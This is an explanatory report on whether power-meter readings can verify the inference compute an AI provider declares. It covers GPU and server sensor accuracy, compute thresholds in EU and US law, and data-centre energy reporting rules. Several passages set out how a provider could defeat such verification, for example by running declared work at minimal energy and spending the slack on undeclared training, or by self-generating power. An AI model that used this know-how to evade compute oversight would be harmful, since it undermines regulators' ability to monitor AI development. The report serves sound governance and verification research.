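# Can metered power draw verify how much inference compute an AI provider uses?

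## What would it mean to check inference compute with a power meter?

Inference compute is the arithmetic that hardware performs when somebody runs a trained AI model, such as a chatbot rewording an email or a program writing software overnight. The developer trains the model beforehand by having it work through a large dataset and adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well. Most of the arithmetic happens on AI accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

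The compute thresholds that governments have set or considered mostly count training compute, but there are reasons to measure inference compute too. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that inference compute tracks how many copies of a model are running and how fast they run. Both affect the risk if the model can do harm.

A provider that had to report such a figure would probably start from tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that language models read and write and that providers bill by. Electricity use is another possible starting point, because every arithmetic step uses some energy and data centres already meter their supply. Nobody has developed this very far as a regulatory tool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a building's power consumption as a coarse proxy for its computing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a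 survey of ways to govern models once they are in use, rates power monitoring of inference as "speculative" and lists no vendor that accounts for energy by request, although the meters exist inside the data centre.

The provider declares how much computation its hardware performed in some period. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body, reads the power meter and estimates the computation from the electricity used to see whether the declaration is plausible. How hard this is depends on what happens between a request arriving and the hardware drawing power.

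### What the hardware does with a request

When someone asks a chatbot to make an email sound less angry, software splits the text into tokens, and the model handles them in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in one pass and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it produces the rest one at a time, with each pass taking the previous token as input. The two phases load the chip very differently, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decode does comparatively little arithmetic and spends most of its time fetching weights and stored results from memory. Fetching also uses electricity, so decode generally does less calculation per joule than prefill.

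Providers make decode less wasteful by batching, which means processing several people's requests together on the same chips. The chips fetch the weights once for the whole batch, which lowers the energy per token. The energy used for the email therefore depends on how many other people are making requests at the same moment.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles a job such as a programmer's request to fix a failing test. The agent sends the instructions to the model, which outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The agent runs the tool, appends the output to the earlier text and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls. If the conversation grows too long,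 the agent also has it compacted into a shorter version, which takes additional processing that the programmer didn't request.

Each round resends everything that came before, so the provider caches the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and the next call only needs to compute the new tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round adds 500 tokens and the job takes 100 rounds. The model would process about 2.5 million input tokens without a cache and 50,000 with one. Bolin notes that the cache only works when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so changing the list of available tools halfway through can invalidate it. Two runs that look nearly identical to the programmer may therefore take very different amounts of arithmetic.

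The version of Codex that Bolin describes runs its tools on the programmer's own computer. The electricity for running the tests therefore goes through a meter in a home or office, and the provider's meter doesn't record it.

### Running the chain backwards

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time. One watt for one second is a joule, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. Computation is measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication or an addition. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one done on numbers with a movable decimal point. People often confuse a chip's speed, which is a number of operations per second and corresponds to power, with a threshold, which is a total number of operations and corresponds to energy.

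Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the link between the two as

P = r × F + P₀

Here P is the power draw, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation costs, and P₀ is the draw that does no arithmetic, such as cooling and idle chips. Added up over a reporting period and turned round, the equation gives the number a verifier wants:

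C = (E − E₀) / r

C is now the total number of operations, E the metered energy, E₀ the overhead energy, and r the average energy per operation. The meter measures only E. If the true r is half what the verifier assumed, the same reading corresponds to twice as many operations. On a given chip, r varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them, and the supply voltage, all of which the operator controls.

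Even with a perfect count of operations, the verifier would still need further steps to get from that count to the email or the failing test. The full chain has five steps.

| From | To | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Building supply | Servers | Cooling and power conversion take a share that varies with the weather and the load. |
| Servers | Accelerator chips | Ordinary processors, memory and fans draw power too, and some machines sit idle in reserve. |
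| Accelerator chips | Operations | The energy per operation varies, and fetching data uses energy without adding to the count. |
| Operations | Tokens | Cached tokens need little new arithmetic, and a large model does more work per token than a small one. |
| Tokens | The user's request | One request may set off many model calls, on machines that serve other people at the same time. |

Google has traced much of this chain using its internal records. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy used by a typical text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant. They measured power at the machines' own supply units, looked up which jobs each machine had run and how long it had been idle, and scaled the result up for the building's overhead. They also had to include supporting models that score, rank, classify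 and route prompts, so even the angry email may pass through more than one model. A verifier with only a meter would know the total energy but would have to get the rest from the provider. The study also didn't need to link energy to a count of operations, the step that matters most here, because it was measuring energy per prompt.

The energy used per token depends on the length of the answer. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, observe that a provider charges by the token while the hardware uses energy over a whole window of work. They model the energy of a batch as a fixed part, mainly prefill and set-up, plus an amount for each decode step. A longer answer spreads the fixed part over more tokens, so the energy per token falls even as the total rises. A verifier who multiplied billed tokens by a standard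 energy per token would therefore get the wrong total whenever the real answers were longer or shorter than those used to set the standard.

### Four claims a provider might make

A provider's report could contain several quite different claims, and a meter serves them unequally.

One claim a provider might make is the total number of operations its hardware performed between January and March. A meter is most useful for checking this kind of claim. Without one, a verifier could multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the hours they were available, but that gives only the most they could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the utilisation of AI chips at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up. Metered energy at least helps to distinguish working chips from idle ones.

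The two sides have to agree on what they are counting. Hardware sometimes repeats a calculation because redoing it is quicker than fetching the stored answer. It then executes more operations than the task requires, and all of them use electricity. Baker and colleagues think this happens mostly in training, and by default they treat the two counts as equal for inference. Agents may complicate that. If the provider's cache has dropped the history of the coding job, the chips repeat the same prefill, and the two sides have to decide whether to count it twice.

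A provider might also claim that all of its compute went to inference and none to training a new model. An energy total can't verify that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as examples of computing that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish from AI training. Only the pattern of power draw over time might help, which requires much finer readings than a monthly bill. Heim and colleagues call estimating the amount of compute "compute accounting" and identifying the type of work "workload classification".

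A provider might also claim that it ran no undeclared workloads. This is harder to show because it covers everything the hardware did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sketches one method, in which the provider accounts for every workload it ran and shows that together they use up the full capacity of its data centres. A meter could supply part of the total that the declared work has to match. It would not reveal a second data centre that the provider never mentioned, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task.

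Matching the total electricity use also proves little unless the declared work took place. A provider could declare enough inference to explain all its electricity use, perform only 60% of it, and use the remaining energy for a secret training run, and the totals would still match. Kimpson and colleagues say that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that declared work ran, and their analysis assumes that it did. In practice, the verifier would need another check, such as rerunning a sample of the work and comparing the results.

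The last claim is about attribution, or how much of the computation belonged to one model or one customer. A building meter measures only the total for everyone. Meters on single servers narrow it down, but batching puts different customers' requests on the same chip at the same time, and no power meter can separate them. Attribution is also partly a matter of convention. When the chip fetches the weights once for sixteen users, the energy of that fetch could be split among them equally or by the length of their answers. The parties need the provider's records to know who was in the batch, and they have to agree on a rule for dividing the energy. According to *Beyond Training*, providers account for cost when they sell access to their models, but those figures do not separate energy from the cost of the infrastructure.

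### Bad estimates and false ones

A declared figure can be wrong because of fraud or error, and auditors have an established way to distinguish them. *ISA (Ireland) 240* (2024), the Irish auditing standard on fraud issued by IAASA, classes a misstatement as fraud if the action behind it was intentional and involved deception, and as error if it was unintentional. The British counterpart, from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), warns that auditors are more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, because people who commit fraud may go to great lengths to conceal it. Both standards cover company accounts, but the reasoning applies fairly easily to compute.

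An honest provider running the coding agent might declare far too much compute because it multiplied all the input tokens it billed by an average number of operations per token, forgetting that most of those tokens came from the cache. A fairly crude meter would reveal the error, since the chips could not have done that much work on so little electricity. The provider would presumably be glad to find the mistake. Because nobody is trying to defeat the measurement, the verifier can use an average energy per operation from ordinary workloads and rely on the power readings that the chips report through their maker's software.

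The same method could fail badly against a provider that wants to hide something. Readings from the chip pass through hardware and software that the provider controls, so the verifier needs an external meter. The verifier also can no longer rely on the average, because the provider can choose how its machines run. In the obvious strategy, which Kimpson and colleagues describe, the provider does its declared work with as little energy as the hardware allows. The verifier cannot tell an efficient run from an inefficient one, so it has to accept any total that an inefficient run would explain. The provider can use the difference for undeclared work, which it can also run efficiently. So a meter that is accurate to a fraction of a percent, and calibrated well enough to correct honest mistakes, can still leave room for a lot of deliberate misreporting.

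A verifier could tighten the range it accepts, but then honest providers start to fail the check. Baker and colleagues note that if the check assumes everybody runs their chips efficiently, a provider that doesn't may be unable to account for all the computation the verifier thinks it did. The provider may have a good reason, such as giving up some efficiency to answer users sooner. When results are ambiguous like this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then open a focused investigation if the explanation doesn't hold up.

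## Do any rules count inference compute or require energy reports?

None of the main AI laws requires a provider to report how much computation it uses to run its models in a month or a year, so a verifier with a power meter would currently have no official declaration to check. Governments' existing rules on computation identify AI models that might be dangerous by how much computation was used to train them, and their electricity rules mostly concern power grids and household bills.

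### What the thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must then evaluate the model, track serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. These requirements have applied since August 2025. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two states have since adopted the same threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

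All of these thresholds apply to training, but some of the computation they count is inference done before a model's release. *Beyond Training* misses this exception when it lists both the European threshold and the revoked American one as not covering inference, though it is nearly right. The AI Act's recitals count computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data, which involves running a trained model to write text for a new model to learn from. California's law counts reinforcement learning, which uses inference to generate a model's many attempts at a task, then adjusts the model's weights according to how well each attempt scored.

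Suppose a developer has a model write solutions to ten thousand programming problems. The EU would count the compute used towards the next model's threshold if the solutions went into that model's training data, but not if they went to paying customers. The chips do much the same work in both cases, so the electricity meter would show much the same reading.

This boundary could become harder to draw. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a loop in which a developer runs a model with a lot of compute to get better answers than it would normally give, trains a new model to produce those answers with much less compute, and then repeats the process with the new model. Google DeepMind did this with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Two copies of its network played 25,000 games against each other, using search to look many moves ahead, and the developers then trained the network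 to predict the moves the search favoured. Most of the computation in such a loop can be inference, although its purpose is training.

### The argument for counting inference

Ord's main concern is the inference that happens after release. A model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning first, or if it makes many attempts and software picks the best one. Drawing on earlier estimates, Ord suggests that ten times more inference on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the long first stage of training. As a rule of thumb, this gives

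log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(pre-training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(inference multiplier)

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute should perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (in orders of magnitude, 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), while remaining well below every threshold in force.

The rule doesn't hold equally for all tasks. Extra inference helps most where software can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, and with work that takes people a long time. It would do little for a task like writing an angry email. Ord noted in early 2025 that many techniques stopped helping beyond some point, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. But that limit was already moving, as OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest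 reasoning model.

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives DeepSeek-R1 as a real case. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a third of the EU's threshold, and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is decent evidence that training compute no longer predicts capability very well. It's weaker evidence for Ord's exchange rate, because DeepSeek also trained R1 specifically to reason at length, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from that of the extra inference.

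*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the same effect as a way for developers to avoid regulation. A developer could keep training compute just below the threshold and make up the difference with more inference compute whenever someone uses the model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than normal can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Performance then levels off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

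Their remedy is to convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. They take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, whose normal inference compute they put at about 10¹¹ operations, and suppose that the developer uses 10¹⁵ instead. They credit this with a hundredfold increase in training compute, which takes the model to 10²⁶ and well past the EU's threshold. (They describe the step from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as three factors of ten, but it is four. The model crosses the threshold either way.)

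Ord's rule gives nearly 10²⁷ for the same model and the same increase. The difference matters in California, where the threshold is 10²⁶, because one method puts the model right at the threshold and the other far above it. Pistillo and Villalobos say that their figures come from experiments not designed for this purpose, and that the exchange rate may differ between tasks.

### Ten thousand times what?

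Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the compute used per request, but the baseline of 10¹¹ operations looks much more like the compute used for a single token.

The usual approximations show why. Training takes about six operations per parameter (model weight) per training token. A developer who wants the best model for a given amount of training compute uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. A training run of 10²⁴ operations therefore produces a model with about 91 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this one needs about 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

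An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would then take about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, more than a thousand times the baseline. If a regulator applied the rule literally to whole requests, a model could cross the threshold by answering a routine question at normal length. The legislator would have to define a normal request, perhaps as one answer of a standard length with no extra reasoning, and update the definition as models changed. For the coding agent fixing a failing test, it isn't obvious whether the request is the programmer's instruction or each of the hundred model calls it leads to.

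Ord has a more basic reason to doubt that adding inference to the threshold would work. The current rules aim to regulate dangerous objects, and a model's training compute is fixed by the time the developer releases it, but its inference compute depends on how somebody uses it. The same weights could fall below the threshold for an email and above it for a difficult proof. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough chips can choose how much inference compute to use, and the developer may never know.

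Ord considers an alternative rule that would cover two groups of models: those above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and those above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, that have had further training to help them benefit from large amounts of inference. Its advantage is that nobody would need to measure inference. A regulator would still have to decide which kinds of further training qualify, and Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut than a single number. Developers now routinely train their models to reason, so the lower threshold might be the one that applies to most models.

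Pistillo and Villalobos see two difficulties with their proposal. Extra inference costs money every time somebody uses the model, while training is a one-off expense, so using extra inference to avoid the threshold may be too expensive to be popular. The regulator might also have very many models to watch. In mathematics and coding, where extra inference helps most, a model trained with only 10²² FLOP could matter to the regulator, and hundreds of models already exceeded 10²³ FLOP when they wrote.

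### A limit on each call, or a total

Caparelli Piochi makes a more modest proposal. A provider would declare the largest reasoning budget anyone can set for a single call to the model, and regulators would test for dangerous capabilities at that setting. This addresses a weakness in testing, because a model that seems harmless after a minute of reasoning may not be harmless after a day. The proposal contains no numerical threshold. Regulators would check the declaration against signed specifications of the provider's interface and auditable logs.

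A power meter would be nearly useless for this check. If one request in a million used 10,000 times the normal amount of compute, those requests would add only about 1% to the provider's total, and ordinary changes in demand could easily hide that. Ord worries most about a similar case, in which somebody uses an enormous amount of inference on a few important tasks and gets the performance of a much larger model.

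A limit per call also misses much of what agents do. Caparelli Piochi points out that an agent's calls can add up to far more compute than training the model took. The coding agent could stay within its declared budget on each of a hundred calls while using a hundred times that budget overall. A limit on each whole task would catch this, but the provider would need to know which calls belonged to the same task, and the software that links them may run on the customer's computer.

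A meter is best suited to checking the total inference compute that a provider or model uses over a month. For regulation, this total matters most if the danger comes from large numbers of capable agents rather than one very long calculation. Existing laws come closest to addressing it when they consider how many people use a model. The AI Act lets the Commission consider the number of registered users when deciding whether a model below 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. In China, a group of scholars proposed a draft law in 2024 that would have covered models above a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use. Neither converts use into a number of operations. Measured by users, a model with a million people who each ask for one recipe a week ranks above a model with a thousand people who run agents day and night, although the second may need far more computation.

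### Who has to report energy

The AI Act does contain an energy requirement. Annex XI lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep and give to regulators on request, including the computation used for training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used. A verifier with a meter would try to do the reverse, estimating compute from energy.

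The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a form on which providers report the energy used for training in megawatt-hours. For inference, they instead report the number of floating-point operations in a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and describe the task and the hardware. The measures differ because the energy used in inference depends on much besides the model, such as how requests are batched. The inference figure gives compute per task, which would help a verifier who also knew the total number of tokens, but the form doesn't require that total.

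Other energy rules apply to buildings. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report to a European database every year. They give the site's total energy use, the share that went to IT equipment, and figures for water, waste heat and renewable power. The public sees only aggregated data. A September 2026 proposal would add a label for data centres.

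The United States has been slower to collect such figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* says the country has no legally binding energy standards specifically for running private data centres. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, says no source measures their energy use comprehensively. In March 2026 EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres. Each company would report on at least one site.

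Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wanted the Energy Information Administration (EIA) to run a mandatory data center survey to help hold companies to their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs (Office of Senator Warren, *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey*, 2026). In a letter of 9 April, the EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied that its pilot surveys were a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026). The pilot questions covered annual electricity consumption, on-site power generation, some server metrics, and power usage effectiveness, which is the whole building's energy use divided by that of its IT equipment.

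On 27 November 2026 the agency formally proposed the national survey in a Federal Register notice for Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey. Voltgrid News reports in *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) that it would cover every American data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. The agency estimates that about 1,400 respondents would file once a year, starting in 2027, with data for the previous year. It expects the paperwork to take 12,200 hours in total, or just under nine hours per response. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

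Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice and nothing on whether companies would have to respond. Given the April letter, the agency probably still intends to make the survey mandatory. A voluntary survey would be much less useful for verification, since a provider with something to hide would presumably ignore it.

Even a mandatory survey might not help an AI regulator much. The agency would publish the results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law limits data collected under it to statistical purposes unless the respondent agrees otherwise, and it excludes regulatory and law enforcement uses that affect an identifiable respondent. A regulator therefore couldn't get one provider's form from the agency to compare with that provider's compute report. The rule seems sensible for a statistical agency, which needs honest answers, but it means a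 compute verifier would need its own legal right to the data.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act also requires utilities to report separately the electricity they sell to data centres, as Edwards explained in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026) when the Senate passed it. President Trump signed the act, which is mainly about permits for energy projects and who pays for new power lines, on 3 December 2026, as the White House announced in *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the agency must change Form 861, its existing annual survey of utilities, to include computing loads.

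Utility figures are useful to a verifier because they come from the utility's own meters, so the AI company can't simply report a smaller number. But they leave out any electricity that a data centre generates itself, and a provider with gas turbines on its own land could power a large part of its computing that way.

Two bills would go further towards reporting on individual sites. Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would have the Energy Information Administration collect and publish information on existing and planned data centres, including their owners and their energy and water use. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading information could be fined up to $1 million a day, according to Edwards's *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (2026). Vindman introduced the bill only in late October, and it will lapse unless Congress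 passes it before the current session ends in early January. Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have proposed a bill aimed at AI data centres above 50 megawatts.

### From kilowatt-hours to a threshold

The AI thresholds and the energy rules differ in both units and scope. A threshold applies to one model, wherever its developer trained it, while an energy report generally covers one site or one utility for a year, regardless of which models ran there.

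| Rule or proposal | What it counts | For what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | Training operations | One model | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training operations | One model | Revoked |
| California's frontier law | Training operations | One model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training operations | One model | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
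| EU Code of Practice form | Operations in a benchmark inference task | One model | Voluntary |
| Caparelli Piochi's declaration | Largest reasoning budget | One model call | Academic proposal |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Energy, with IT equipment separate | One site, yearly | In force |
| Form EIA-872 | Energy | One site, yearly | Open for comment |
| Form 861 under the new US act | Electricity sold to data centres | One utility, yearly | Signed into law |

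Suppose a regulator obtained the energy figures for a single site. The smallest data centre in the proposed American survey has 1 megawatt of IT equipment, which would use 8,760 megawatt-hours, or about 3.2 × 10¹³ joules, if it ran at full power for a year. If each operation used one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), this would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for a model. If each operation used ten picojoules, it would be enough for only a third of the threshold. Both energy values are round numbers for illustration, but they show that the regulator couldn't tell from the site's energy use alone whether it performed more than 10²⁵ operations in a year.

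The regulator could use the data to calculate an upper limit on compute by assuming the lowest energy per operation that the hardware can achieve. A site whose IT equipment used 1 gigawatt-hour in a year could not have trained a model past the EU's threshold that year unless its chips used about a third of a picojoule or less per operation. This might be an easy way to rule out small sites and decide where to send inspectors. It wouldn't rule out a developer that had divided the training among several small sites.

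For large sites, the ceiling is too high to be much use. A data centre with 50 megawatts of IT equipment could use 438 gigawatt-hours in a year. At one picojoule per operation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 gigawatt-hours, or 6% of that. A provider could attribute that amount to having more customers than the year before, and the annual figure wouldn't be enough to disprove this. If the report covered a whole campus, it wouldn't show which building had used the electricity.

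The documents that Annex XI requires are more promising, because they list both operations and energy for the same model. If a provider declared 10²⁶ operations and 30 gigawatt-hours for a training run, the regulator could divide the energy by the operations, get about 1.1 picojoules per operation, and ask whether the provider's chips could plausibly achieve that. The check works only if the provider measured the energy. If it estimated the energy from the number of operations, as the Act permits, the two figures would agree even if both were wrong.

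## How is the power draw of AI hardware metered, and how accurately?

An AI data centre has power meters at several levels, from sensors beside the chips to the utility's meter on the incoming supply. These meters differ in what equipment they cover, how often they take readings, how accurate they are, and how easily the operator could change the result.

### Sensors on the GPU

NVIDIA's GPUs measure their own power. On most models since about 2012, the current flows through a shunt, which is a resistor with a very low, known resistance. A small circuit measures the voltage across the shunt and calculates the current from it. Software reads the result through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or the command-line tool nvidia-smi. The reading covers the GPU and its memory, but not the server's CPUs, fans or power supplies.

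Yang, Adámek and Armour ran the most thorough test of these sensors in *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023). On more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations, they ran a program that switched the GPU between high and low power at controlled intervals. For about 20 GPUs that they had on hand, they also connected an external meter between the power supply and the card and logged its readings 5,000 times a second.

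They found that the A100 and H100, two of NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs, updated the power reading every 100 milliseconds but measured power for only 25 of those milliseconds. Suppose a job alternates between drawing 500 watts for 50 milliseconds and 100 watts for 50 milliseconds. Its average draw is 300 watts, but the sensor will report 500 if it always measures during the 500-watt phase.

When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs once each and added up the power readings, the energy totals were off by 39% on average and by up to 70%. They reduced the average error to about 5% by repeating each program for several seconds, varying its timing and discarding the readings from the start of the run. The gaps between measurement windows should matter less to a verifier who wants a three-month total, because varied work will fall inside and outside the windows fairly evenly. An operator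 could try to time its work to avoid the windows, but users can't control when the windows start.

The remaining 5% is mostly a calibration error. Shunts vary slightly, so each card reads consistently high or low, by up to about 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700. Measuring for longer doesn't reduce this error. Averaging over thousands of cards might, if some read high and others low, but Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed. Some of the disagreement may also come from their external meter, whose current reading could be off by half an amp, which is 4% for a card drawing 150 watts and a little over 1% for one drawing 420.

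NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) gives a 5% accuracy figure only for Fermi and Kepler, two chip generations from the early 2010s, though people often cite it as NVIDIA's figure for current chips. The nvidia-smi documentation instead gave an accuracy of 5 watts, which Yang's tests contradicted. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) rely on the 5% figure for H100s and cite a separate study that supports it. The figure may well be about right, but for modern chips the evidence comes from outside researchers rather than a commitment by NVIDIA.

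The same command can also return different measurements on different machines. According to NVIDIA, the standard NVML function gives the average power over the past second on most recent GPUs, but an instantaneous value on the A100's chip and older ones. Driver updates in 2023 changed the averaging period on some cards from one second to a tenth of a second and then back. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading included the processor's power. A verifier would need to know the chip, driver version and exact query used for each reading.

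Many data-centre GPUs also have a counter that adds up the energy used over time. Vellaisamy and colleagues preferred it to the power reading because one-second averages blur short stretches of decode. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found that workstation and consumer cards generally lack the counter. The university's server cards from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation had one, even though nvidia-smi's list of fields had indicated otherwise. The researchers' software labels every energy figure with how it was obtained and never accepts a zero as a measurement. A regulator could reasonably ask for both practices, since a counter that failed and returned zero would make a provider's energy use look too low.

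### Tests on newer chips

Tests on recent hardware are smaller. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), researchers plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a Blackwell gaming card, into a consumer smart plug and compared the two readings every second. They collected 13,571 pairs over 49 workloads. After they excluded the workloads designed to keep the ordinary processor busy, the best fit was

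wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU power + 76 W

The rest of the computer drew the 76 watts. The slope is surprisingly low. A computer's power supply loses some energy, so each extra watt at the GPU should take slightly more than a watt from the wall. Either the GPU's sensor read a few percent high, the plug read low, or other parts drew less power when the GPU was busy. The disagreement is within the range that Yang's tests suggest.

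Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, compared power readings from the GPU's sensor with external measurements of the whole machine for two older cards, the L40 and the Quadro RTX 5000. The two rose and fell together almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), with a constant gap for the rest of the machine. This correlation shows that the sensor is a good guide to changes in power, but it is weaker evidence that the number of watts is right, since a sensor that always read 10% low would correlate equally well.

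For AMD's chips, the best comparison comes from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose server boards have a second set of sensors. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) found that the on-chip readings were consistently about 9% lower than the board's. The board's sensors measure the electricity before a final reduction in voltage, which wastes some of it. That loss, rather than sensor error, probably explains most of the gap, which McDaniel and colleagues expected to be 5% to 10%. But the board's sensors can themselves be off by up to 5%, so the comparison can't show exactly how accurate the chip's sensors are.

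AMD's on-chip energy counter updates every millisecond, compared with every 100 milliseconds for the board. But the chip's averaged power reading takes a few seconds to catch up when the chip goes from idle to full power.

### The rest of the server

Intel's processors have energy counters called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which cover the processor and its memory. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) reports that they sample about every millisecond and are off by no more than 2 watts in 95% of cases, depending on the workload. Vercellino and colleagues cite a 99% correlation between RAPL readings and power measured at the supply for Intel processors, but found no similar test for AMD's.

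Operators measure a whole server's power with the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which reads sensors on the server's board through a small management computer that runs separately from the main system. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all three interfaces on a server with two Blackwell GPUs, reading NVML and RAPL ten times a second and IPMI once a second. RAPL and IPMI agreed on the processors' power to within 0.6%. This agreement supports the processor readings, but nobody checked the server's total against an external meter.

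A verifier can't easily estimate a server's energy use from its GPUs alone. In Luo's tests, GPU counters missed 41% to 45% of the server's energy. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used simple regressions to predict a machine's total energy from NVML, and the average error was between 28.5% and 44.2% for each of 12 language models. The manufacturer's power rating isn't a much better substitute. Vercellino and colleagues describe an earlier study in which servers with H100s, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, peaked at 8.4 while training models.

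External instruments can be far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) connected a calibrated laboratory analyser to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s and recorded power every 100 milliseconds. The analyser's stated error is 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. If one power supply draws 1 kilowatt and the range is 4 kilowatts, the error is about 2.3 watts, or 0.23%. Installing such an instrument on every server would be expensive and would require disconnecting each one.

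A clamp-on probe avoids the second problem. It closes around a live cable and measures the magnetic field that the current produces, so an inspector could fit one without switching anything off. Yang and colleagues note that people consider clamps less accurate than shunts. A clamp also measures only current, so to get power, the inspector has to measure the voltage too, and its timing relative to the current. Assuming a supply of 230 volts when it is really 235 would add an error of about 2%.

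### Racks and the panels that feed them

Meta has published an unusually detailed check of rack-level power readings at a 150-megawatt data centre with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Each rack's power supply contains a metering chip that sends a reading every 100 milliseconds. A processor averages these over one second, and the monitoring system logs the result every few seconds.

In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), Ardestani, Piga and colleagues compared these readings with those from an oscilloscope on one rack's input and from sensors on the distribution panels, each of which feeds several racks. The rack readings were consistently too high. They suspect that the averaging methods differ and that the power supplies report conservatively high values, since a reading that is too low could lead the operator to overload a circuit. They now use the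 70th percentile of each minute's rack readings, which closely matches the panel sensor readings.

A meter that reads high would make an honest provider appear to have done more computation than it declared. The verifier could correct the readings, but Meta calculated its own correction by comparing rack readings with panel readings. Without an independent panel reading, the verifier would have to rely on the provider for the size of the correction.

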